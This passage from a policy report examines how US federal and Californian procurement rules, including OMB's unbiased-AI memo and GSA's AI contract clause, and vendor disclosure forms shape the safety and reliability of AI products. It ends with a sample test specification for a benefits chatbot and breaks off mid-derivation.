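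The government might reasonably worry that a future version of Claude would refuse in a situation that its tests had missed. At the May hearing, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this concern applies to every vendor's models, and it is close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

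### The order and memo on "unbiased AI"

A government can also use its purchasing to influence how models answer questions. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies how to carry out the order.

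The order sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires that a model not manipulate its answers in favour of an ideology, and that its developers not deliberately build partisan judgements into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

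Every new federal contract for a language model must require compliance with both principles, and agencies should add the requirement to existing contracts where practicable. Vendors must supply four things:

- The acceptable use policy, in which the developer describes appropriate and inappropriate uses.
- A model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results.
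- Guides or other resources for users.
- A way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

If their planned use calls for it, agencies can also request the hidden instructions that tell the model how to respond, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias and accuracy tests, and any changes a reseller has made. OMB wants them to avoid demanding very sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

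The cards are the most useful of the mandatory disclosures because they can warn an agency about known risks before it buys. But the vendor or developer writes them, OMB sets no minimum score, and a general test may not resemble the agency's work. The acceptable use policy is also useful as a warning, and an agency could learn a lot from it even if it did not want the vendor to enforce it. OMB asks civilian agencies to collect these policies, the same sort of document whose restrictions Hegseth refused to accept.

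Some of the optional disclosures would be even more useful. Results on both ambiguous and straightforward questions can show whether a model guesses when it should say it doesn't know. A list of blocked outputs could have alerted the CDC to likely refusals. An agency that gets a model through a reseller needs to know about the reseller's changes, because the developer's test results may no longer apply.

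A vendor might test a model's political neutrality by asking it the same question about two political parties and comparing the answers. This could reveal slanted advice, but not whether the model reads a benefits rule correctly. Agencies can also ask whether a developer modified its model to comply with another government's regulations. The answer could help them spot foreign censorship, but an official might also hold a safety improvement against the vendor because it was made for foreign regulators.

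The truth-seeking principle is closer to what this report calls reliability, and a chatbot that admitted uncertainty would have served New York's business owners better. But the memo sets no maximum rate of false answers. Unless the agency adds a test, a requirement to be "truthful" has the same weakness as the city's claim that its chatbot was "trusted".

The memo does not bind national security systems, so it had little bearing on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration, AI that officials examine as part of an investigation, and work on testing standards for general use. Agencies need not apply it to free, open-source models, but they should check them before use. For other kinds of AI, such as a program that reads medical scans,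 each agency decides whether the requirements apply. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

OMB tells agencies to enforce the principles by making the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies could enforce a limit on dangerous errors the same way, but OMB does not ask them to in its memo.

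### One contract, several effects on safety

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for AI bought through its contracts. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing to produce output or carry out an analysis on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have overridden the vendor's own terms and made a contractor supplying another company's model responsible for that company's compliance.

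The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected in April with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Protect Democracy Project. EFF accepts that governments can properly use purchasing to pursue policy goals. But it argued in *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) that the government interprets surveillance law loosely and finds loopholes in it, so "lawful" is too weak a limit. It also thought vendors would have to disable safeguards they considered necessary, and that the tools would become less safe and less useful.

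EFF was right about the direction of the change but probably overstated how far it went. GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would have had to give up its contractual limits and perhaps switch off separate filters, but it could apparently have kept any caution the model had learned in training. It is unclear how GSA would have treated a refusal that came from training and also reflected company policy. An agency and a vendor could also have agreed on different licence terms for a particular order, if the vendor had enough bargaining power.

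Other parts of the draft would have made AI safer for the buyer. The table gives the likely effects of six of its terms.

| Term in GSA's draft | Limits on use | Reliability in use | Protection of the buyer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government may use the system for any lawful purpose | Weaker | Little effect | Little effect |
| No refusals based on vendor policy | Weaker | Fewer needless refusals, but more use on tasks the system does badly | Little effect |
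| Government may test the system at any time with its own questions | Little effect | Stronger | Little effect |
| Vendor must report weakened safeguards within seven days | Slightly stronger | Stronger | Little effect |
| Vendor may not train its models on government data | Little effect | Possibly weaker | Stronger |
| Vendor's staff may see government data only when strictly necessary | Harder to enforce | Possibly weaker | Stronger |

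The testing term addresses one complaint about city contracts, which is that vendors calculate their own performance figures. The draft would have let GSA keep its test questions secret and suspend a system until the vendor fixed any problems. Vendors would also have had to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. These terms would have given agencies a chance to catch unreliable products, though the draft set no limit on acceptable errors.

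The data terms that keep a vendor from reading an agency's prompts prevent it from leaking them, but also from noticing when an official uses the system to track political opponents. The terms also make it harder for vendors to learn from mistakes. The draft barred them from improving their products with feedback that contained confidential government data, which a report of a serious error might well include. These restrictions may still be worthwhile for tax or medical records, but an agency that adopts them has to do more of its own monitoring.

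GSA's draft terms gave more weight to security and unbiased AI than to harmful or unreliable output. Vendors had 72 hours to report a security incident, such as a data breach, but harmful advice from a chatbot would probably not have counted as one. A vendor would also have had to pay reasonable shutdown costs if an agency terminated its contract for breaking the unbiased-AI principles, but the draft had no matching term for a dangerously unreliable system.

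GSA removed the lawful-purposes term in June, and a revised clause has been in force since October 2026. Civilian agencies are therefore freer to accept a vendor's limits on how its AI is used. The change did not affect Hegseth's January instruction, which covers the Defense Department's own AI contracts.

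## Is a government a large enough customer to change what vendors sell?

GSA can set the terms of its AI clause, but it needs companies willing to accept them. After it revised the clause, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). How long a vendor can hold out depends on what it would lose by refusing the contract.

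### The share at stake

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers US federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. In contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, agencies committed $7.2 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, but vendors cannot count on money that agencies have not yet committed.

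The count is rough because it misses AI built into ordinary software, like the chatbot in GSA's maintenance system, and includes services as well as products. Spending has also risen so steeply that the current annual figure is probably well above the average.

The federal government is a small customer in the AI market. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026. More than half of that would go to infrastructure and about 18% to software, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. Federal AI contracts total $2.9 billion a year, about 0.6% of the software portion.

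The share is even smaller for a single contract with a leading developer. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so for a growing company it exceeds the past year's revenue. But a single contract would also be a small share of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue reported in Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026).

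| Public spending | Amount per year | As a share of Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, at its maximum value | $100 million | 0.12% |
| All the federal AI contracts above, if Anthropic had received every dollar | $2.9 billion | 3.6% |
| One state AI contract of median size, treated as a year's spending | $1 million | 0.001% |

The middle row is deliberately generous. According to Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate federal contract value. These firms may pay developers for models, but those payments would be only part of what the firms receive from the government.

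A government's leverage can also shrink quickly. Anthropic put its run rate at just over $5 billion in August 2025, soon after it signed the Pentagon agreement, so $100 million a year was about 2% of its revenue. Fourteen months later, the same amount was about an eighth of 1%.

A contract can cover a vendor's compliance costs even if the government accounts for only a small share of its sales, so a small share alone is no reason to refuse. The share matters when a requirement would change the product that everyone else buys. Suppose an agency wants a more cautious chatbot, and the extra caution would drive away some private customers. If public and private sales are equally profitable, Anthropic would lose money on a $100 million contract if the change reduced its other sales by more than about 0.12%.

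A government can get changes that other customers welcome or never notice. If other customers would dislike a change, the vendor will probably refuse to make it or build a separate government version.

### Where the state is the main customer

Palantir, by contrast, earned about 55% of its $2.9 billion revenue in 2024 from governments. If all of them made the same change a condition of buying, and government sales were as profitable as commercial ones, Palantir would be better off agreeing even if it lost every commercial customer.

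The difference comes from what the companies sell. A hospital, a bank and a student can all use a general chatbot, but a system for finding military targets has very few lawful private buyers. The state therefore has the most bargaining power over products that hardly anyone else buys, which is an awkward trade-off for people who want to use purchasing to make AI safer. A safer targeting system would matter a great deal to the people near the target but do little for private customers.

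Bargaining power within the US government is concentrated in the Department of Defense. It accounts for 98.9% of the potential value in Denford and colleagues' latest count, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies combined. The Department of Health and Human Services has $138 million. The ten largest defence AI awards of fiscal 2025 totalled $38.3 billion, according to a trade-press article, ExecutiveGov's *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025*.

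The agency that told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" thus has by far the most to spend, while agencies that might want a careful benefits chatbot have much less. It is also hard for outsiders to find out what the military asks for. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

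Public bodies buy most police technology, but in the United States the buying is split among roughly 18,000 law-enforcement agencies, and a vendor can usually do without any one of them. Unless the agencies act together, they have less bargaining power than their combined share of the market suggests.

### Facial recognition in China

Some of the best evidence on how public contracts affect an AI company's later products comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts, held by only 1,095 of the companies.

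A company that analyses street video for the police is paid for the work and can also train its software on the video. It can then use the same data or algorithm in a commercial product, such as one that tracks shoppers around a store. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

To separate the effect of the data from everything else a contract brings, such as cash, reputation and political connections, the researchers compared companies that had all won contracts from public security agencies. The contracts differed in whether they came from a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with more or fewer new surveillance cameras per person than the median.

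Suppose companies with the camera-rich contracts went from three new commercial products in the three years before the contract to eight in the three years after, while the others went from three to six. Winning any contract might explain the three extra products both groups gained, and richer data might explain the other two. These totals are invented, but the real difference was also about two additional commercial products over three years.

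Companies in the two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. The researchers also considered and rejected other explanations, including easier access to capital and ties to local officials. Companies with data-rich contracts produced more government software too, so the public work did not simply displace the commercial work. A machine-learning model sorted products into government and commercial with a median accuracy of 72%, and this is probably the weakest part of the measurement, though the researchers set the model to be cautious about labelling a product commercial.

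Bombardini (2021), discussing an earlier version of this work in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, credited it and a companion paper with being the first to show that government AI purchases have important spillovers on commercial AI. The finding supports the idea that a public contract can steer what a company builds for other customers. But Beraja and colleagues counted new products and major upgrades, not false matches or wrongful arrests, so they cannot tell whether any of the products were safer. They also measured the effect of the data, not the effect of a requirement that an agency writes into a contract.

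The study nevertheless suggests that governments could also bargain with data. A health service that spends too little to interest a large developer may hold medical records that the developer cannot get elsewhere, and it could offer access in return for strict safety testing. Access could raise the developer's profit from other customers, but it would weaken protection of the public's data. GSA's draft clause would have prevented this exchange by barring vendors from training their models on government data.

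A government can be a large and influential customer without wanting a product that is safer for the people it watches. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases helped suppress it.

### Government editions of chatbots

Unlike a carmaker, an AI developer can make a separate government edition cheaply. It can start with the same base model and change where the model runs, add a filter or train it further.

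In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, where they controlled security and privacy. It had many of the same features as OpenAI's edition for large companies. An agency could therefore get better protection for its data without any change to the model that other customers used.

Anthropic also changed how its models behaved for Claude Gov, announcing in June 2025 that they would refuse less often when working with classified information and would better understand intelligence and defence documents. Fewer refusals may be an improvement for an intelligence analyst, but Anthropic had good reason not to make the same change for the public.

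Keeping a government improvement separate costs a developer little more than sharing it, so whether private customers benefit depends on whether the developer changes its base model or only the government edition. Suppose an agency demands fewer wrong answers about housing benefits. If the developer retrains its base model to admit uncertainty more often, all its customers may get a more reliable chatbot. If it connects the government edition to a library of housing rules, only the agency's users benefit.

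A buyer that wants spillover could ask the vendor to offer the same safeguard to commercial customers as an option. Ford offered air bags this way after supplying them to GSA. An option costs the vendor much less than changing every product, because customers who dislike it can decline it. However, only customers who know and care about the risk are likely to choose it.

### Cybersecurity rules as a test

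For years, the US government has used its purchasing to demand better cybersecurity. FedRAMP, its approval system for cloud services, is supposed to let agencies reuse a single security review, so that a provider doesn't have to start again with each agency. This pools the agencies' demand, and it has had some success. GAO found in a 2019 audit that authorisations by the 24 agencies it surveyed had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years.

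But 15 of those agencies told GAO that they did not always use the programme. One was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. GAO also surveyed 47 providers, and 31 reported that agencies had used their services without FedRAMP approval in fiscal 2017. A provider has less reason to pay for approval if it can make the sale anyway. In a 2024 GAO review, estimates of the cost of approval ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions.

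Amazon and Microsoft also run separate versions of their clouds for US government customers. Private customers may still benefit from better security practices across each company, but they don't automatically get the protections the government gets.

Defence suppliers are a harder test of the sceptics' case, because many of them depend on the Pentagon. Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. For years the companies largely assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently apply even basic protections, such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The Pentagon had considerable bargaining power and detailed requirements, but for a long time it did too little to check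 compliance.

The Department of Defense responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. Companies that handle less sensitive information can assess themselves, while many others need an outside assessor. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years. The estimate excludes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because companies were already supposed to meet them.

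If the assessment costs $35,000 a year, a machine shop with a 10% profit margin needs $350,000 of annual defence sales to pay for it. A shop that sells the department $100,000 of parts a year would do better to stop unless certification wins it other customers. The requirement is therefore likely to drive away companies for which defence is a sideline, which are also the ones most likely to carry better practices into private markets.

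It is too early to say how many suppliers the department has lost because of the certification. GAO found that the number of small businesses winning defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, but critics who blame the scheme for that decline are wrong, because certification became a contract condition only later. Still, the department has so few small suppliers left that it should worry about losing more.

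### Buying together

Public buyers would have to spend about $810 million a year with Anthropic to account for 1% of its run rate. That is roughly 800 median-sized state contracts, all containing the same requirement. The GovAI Coalition's shared forms and contract terms make this coordination easier, but its members still buy separately and set their own thresholds.

GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for federal agencies as a group. In September 2026 OpenAI moved from a flat fee to a discount based on usage, according to Robles's *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (2026). This may give the government more leverage, because GSA can withhold more money from vendors when agencies pay for what they use than it could under the earlier, nearly free deals.

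California has also pooled demand across state and local agencies. In June 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that they could get Claude at half price through a new state technology portal, along with training and technical support, according to Maxwell's *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (2026).

Agencies can agree on a discount more easily than on safety, because everyone wants to pay less and few know what error rate they should accept. A large discount also uses up bargaining power. A vendor that normally makes a 30% margin would lose money on each sale at half price, unless its costs fell too. It might still want the deal to gain future customers, but it would have little reason to pay for a new safeguard to keep the contract. A pooled buyer that cares about safety could accept a smaller discount and ask for independent testing instead.

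### California's order on AI vendors

Three months before the Claude deal, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to look at what else California might demand from AI companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), dated March 30, calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The governor's office presented the order as an alternative to the federal approach in *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

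The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. In them, companies would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. Separate recommendations would cover how to avoid contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

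California's AI order itself sets no standard that a vendor could fail, though some commentators expected it to have a large effect. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal newsletter, predicted that the state's terms would probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* claimed that the standards would begin to control access to the state's economy on July 28, but that date was only the deadline for recommendations.

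Attestation would be a weak test, as the defence suppliers showed when they vouched for their own cybersecurity. California would also need to know which systems to check. In 2026 it reported six high-risk systems in use, a year after reporting none, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The state agreed the Claude deal a month before the recommendations on certification were due.

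Federal and Californian terms may also conflict. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the order also directs state agencies to review federal procurement designations. A model that treats benefit applicants alike regardless of race should satisfy both governments' terms on bias. But if a developer adjusts a model's answers to correct what California regards as harmful bias, a federal official may regard the adjustment as a partisan judgement. If the developer cannot meet both demands with one model, it can sell each government a separate edition, and neither government will have changed the product that everyone else uses.

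Fragmentation can also protect a vendor that refuses to remove a safeguard. California's chief information security officer must review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds one improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. California made its deal with Anthropic despite the federal security-risk label (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). State sales could not replace what Anthropic stood to lose from a federal blacklist, but other customers could see that a large public buyer still trusted the company.

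By September, Newsom was asking for broader powers. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested recommendations on changes to the state's AI safety laws, such as placing independent auditors in large developers' laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for their most capable models. The resulting proposals, published in November, include mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

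These are still proposals, but if enacted, they would apply whether or not a company sold anything to the state. California is unusually well placed to enforce such rules because, by its own count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. It has far more influence over those companies as a lawmaker than as a customer that buys Claude at half price.

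## Can a safety property be written into a contract and checked?

California's planned certifications would rely on companies vouching for themselves. GSA's clause for large language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026, goes further by letting agencies test a model themselves and stop using it. But the clause requires only "reasonable efforts" from vendors on accuracy, so an agency that wants a firm limit on wrong answers has to write one into its own order.

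### What the GSA clause requires

The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, chatbot, AI agent or similar tool, if the model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses the model only on its own internal systems, according to a law firm's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that officials can use before formal rulemaking. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations, according to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026). Officials may add new terms to existing contracts, but must give the vendor something in return.

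The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including "click-wrap" agreements, which a user accepts by clicking a button. City employees who sign up for AI tools on the vendor's standard terms don't have this protection.

A contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. It has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less accurate or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards. According to Law Zava's technology-management blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the seven-day notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found.

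Both deadlines have gaps. Wrong advice about someone's benefits may not violate the clause, because the vendor has promised only reasonable efforts to be accurate. And the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so a vendor that never checks for changes never has to report one. Suppose a chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day, and an update raises its rate of harmful answers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Even if the vendor notices immediately, the chatbot can give about 140 harmful answers before the vendor has to tell anyone, compared with 14 in a normal week.

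The government's own rights are stronger. It can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must impose the clause on subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the model and handle government data.

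If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. The cap applies only to shutdown costs and does not determine who compensates a person who lost money by following the chatbot's advice.

### What changed after the June draft

GSA published a draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It received more than 75 comments. Many companies objected to the flow-down terms, which would have covered the model's whole supply chain, including businesses with no part in the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

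The draft was particularly hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of these models. Nvidia pointed out that a company that publishes a model may never see any government data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its head of external affairs wrote. GSA largely accepted this argument. The October clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, so a developer that only publishes its model appears to escape the flow-down duties.

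Palantir complained from the opposite position, as the seller of a platform on which customers can run other companies' models. It objected to being held to the rule for models it cannot control, calling this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", according to Will. It wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. GSA kept the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause, but requires it to make only "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors.

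GSA also dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which vendors and civil-liberties groups had criticized. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology expected the pared-back version to do much less harm, but he worried that an administration could still interpret words such as "objectivity" broadly to put political pressure on a vendor. Agencies can still ask for documents about the "unbiased AI principles".

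Vendors gained more control over their own material too. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), asked GSA to protect content that a contractor develops independently after winning the contract, as well as content it already owned. The October definition covers both. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, also asked that the clause override vendors' terms only on the security and confidentiality of government data, but GSA kept the broader override.

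The final October clause is tougher on vendors in some respects. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, but the final clause sets no such end point. The draft also exempted models embedded in a common commercial product "such as a word processor", while the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature. This could matter for agencies whose office software gains AI features in an update.

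The June draft already included two terms that favour vendors. It capped shutdown costs, and it required that the vendor get written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause (Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)).

GSA therefore ended up with a broad power to stop using a model and a much weaker promise about how well the model will work. An agency with a good alternative can suspend a bad chatbot, but an agency that depends on the chatbot needs the vendor to fix it, and a specific promise would be more useful for that.

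### Promises an agency can check

An agency can easily check whether a report arrived on time. Showing that a vendor made too little effort is harder, because the vendor has most of the evidence.

| Subject | What the contractor owes | What an agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | A report within 72 hours | The date, once the agency knows about the violation |
| Weakened safeguards | A report within seven days of identifying the change | The date, if it can find out when the contractor identified the change |
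| Accuracy | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty | The error rate, although a high one does not prove a lack of effort |
| New versions | Reasonable efforts to provide access for 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 before a minor one | Whether access came, although its absence does not prove a breach |
| Government tests | Best efforts to provide tools for testing the live system | Whether the tools work |
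| Activity records | A summary of actions, sources and human access, as far as the system records them | Whether the summary matches a trial task |
| Deletion at the end | Secure deletion of government data and custom models, with written documentation | The documentation, but not every backup |

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 question in 50. The agency could run a test, count the harmful answers and withhold payment if the contract set a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the vendor had promised only reasonable efforts, the agency would have to argue about how the vendor designed, trained and configured the model. The vendor could reply that it had followed normal industry practice and that all chatbots make mistakes.

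Companies have a fair reason to prefer the softer promise. Palantir argued against making a platform provider responsible for "every aspect" of another company's probabilistic system. A reseller can't guarantee that a model will never be wrong, and would have to charge a great deal for the risk if it promised that. But a maximum failure rate already allows for some mistakes. A reseller can't retrain another company's model, but it can test the model before offering it, add its own checks, or choose a different one. If no available model is good enough, it can decline to bid, which is useful for the agency to know.

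A best-efforts standard makes more sense where a contractor has little control. If the developer of the underlying model decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the customer within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to the replacement. Zava gives the example of a Claude model due to retire on November 30, 2026, for which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice. A contractor that took the full five business days would leave its customer with 54 days. That would still be enough time for an agency with a test ready, though Zava warns that an evaluation window is of little use to a customer without its own test suite.

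The record-keeping duty also depends on the product's design, because the contractor must summarize details such as an AI agent's intermediate steps and the sources it retrieved only if the system records them. An agency that wants to investigate errors should therefore specify the records it needs before it buys. Even complete records would not explain why a model gave an answer, and the clause states that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's internal reasoning.

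### The European model clauses

European public buyers can use a set of voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a community of buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. Software that assesses eligibility for public benefits is generally high-risk under the Act, but a chatbot that only explains the eligibility rules may not be.

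| Subject | GSA's clause | European clauses, high-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may test the live system with its own questions | The supplier must test before delivery, and in the buyer's own environment if asked |
| Audit | The contractor shows compliance through subcontractors' attestations and records of its checks on them | The buyer may audit compliance, and the supplier must cooperate |
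| Logs | The contractor provides a summary of the activity that the system records | The supplier must build in automatic logging |
| Accuracy | Reasonable efforts | The parties write the measures and levels into an annex |

The American approach to testing is better for a buyer with enough expertise, because a supplier that runs its own tests may choose easy ones. A small city without testers might get more from the European clauses, which at least require the supplier to run tests and document them. The European terms on logs are stronger, because the supplier cannot avoid them by selling a system that records nothing.

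The accuracy annex is the most useful part of the model clauses for a buyer who wants to specify a safety property, but the buyer has to fill it in. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer could write a strict error limit into the annex and still have no clear right to withhold payment when the system exceeds it.

### What vendors disclose when asked

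An agency would want to know how well existing products perform before it sets a limit. The AI FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition's form for vendors, includes this among its 23 open-ended questions. The coalition has grown to more than 600 public organizations, and hundreds of vendors have used the form.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms. Two researchers with expertise in evaluating AI reviewed the answers. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, so a purchasing official reading them would have had none to check. Twenty-two got the lowest score for their information on training data.

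The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and spent months observing the coalition's work. They found that agencies wanted to use the forms to assess risks and check vendors' claims, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a minor obligation. Vendors worried about legal liability, what competitors could learn, and how readers would interpret their answers, and they had little to gain from giving more detail.

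These worries make sense for an individual company. Suppose one vendor reports that 3% of its chatbot's answers are wrong, and a rival leaves the question blank. The first vendor has been more helpful, but an official comparing the two forms may remember only the 3%. The coalition also publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, where competitors and lawyers can read them as well as customers. Its review mostly checks whether a form is complete, so a form with vague answers in every box can pass.

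Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are a worthwhile way to start a conversation. A form gives both sides a common description of the product, and the agency can follow up with meetings, its own tests or an outside evaluation. This seems right, particularly for officials who don't know what to ask about AI. If a form is missing an error rate, they can ask about it at the next meeting. The conversation will be more useful if the vendor knows that the agency may refuse to buy, as one city's IT director did when a vendor called its performance figures "proprietary".

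The study's findings probably apply more to small vendors than to the largest AI developers, since no vendor interviewed worked for an organization with more than 200 people. Participants came from organizations in the coalition and from agencies evaluating or using AI. Companies that take part in a transparency project may be more open than average, so other vendors' answers could be even less informative.

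Agencies could get better answers by changing vendors' incentives. The researchers suggest separating disclosures for different audiences and rewarding vendors for useful detail. An agency might accept a short public form but require every finalist to submit full test results in confidence, and reject any bid that omitted them. Vendors could then report their errors without giving an advantage to rivals that didn't report theirs.

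### A specification for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a state agency wants a chatbot that explains benefit rules to the public but cannot approve or change a claim. Its contract could include the following terms:

1. Property: A harmful error is a reply that would cause a person who followed it to lose a benefit they were entitled to, miss a deadline, or claim money they would later have to repay. Leaving out an important condition counts as an error if it would have the same result.
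2. Threshold: The chatbot must make fewer than one harmful error per 1,000 questions, shown with 95% confidence. It must also give a useful reply to at least 90% of the questions that the agency's rules can answer.
3. Test set: The agency draws 10,600 questions at random from those the public asked by phone, online and in person during the past year. It removes personal details, keeps the questions from the vendor and puts them to the chatbot as configured for the public. A caseworker grades each reply. A benefits lawyer reviews every suspected harmful error and a random tenth of the other replies. The chatbot meets the error threshold if it makes no more than five harmful errors.
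4. Re-test after updates: The vendor gives 30 days' notice before any change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its source documents that could alter replies. The old version stays in service until the new one passes on freshly drawn questions. An urgent security fix can go live first, but the test must follow within 30 days. The agency also repeats the test every year and after any major change in benefit rules.
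5. Remedy: The agency pays nothing for the service until the chatbot first passes. If a live version fails, the vendor restores the last version that passed within 24 hours, or takes the chatbot offline if that version is out of date. Fees stop until a version passes, and the vendor pays for the repeat test. After two consecutive failures the agency may terminate for default. The agency compensates anyone who lost money by following a harmful reply, and the vendor reimburses it up to the value of one year's fees.

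The compensation term gives claimants a remedy they would not get from an ordinary error limit, which only the agency can enforce. They would still have to show they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the agency should let them save a copy of the conversation.

The limit on repeat attempts is there because a bad chatbot can pass by luck. A chatbot with an error rate right at the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing each time. If the vendor could try ten times with new questions, the chatbot's chance of passing at least once would be about 40%.

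### How many questions are enough

The rule that gave the highest plausible crash rate for the FABULOS buses also gives the number of questions needed here. To derive it, suppose a chatbot has a probability p of making a harmful error on each question, and its errors are independent. Its chance of answering n questions without a harmful error is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the agency needs a test that a chatbot with rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing without an error. It therefore sets

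(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

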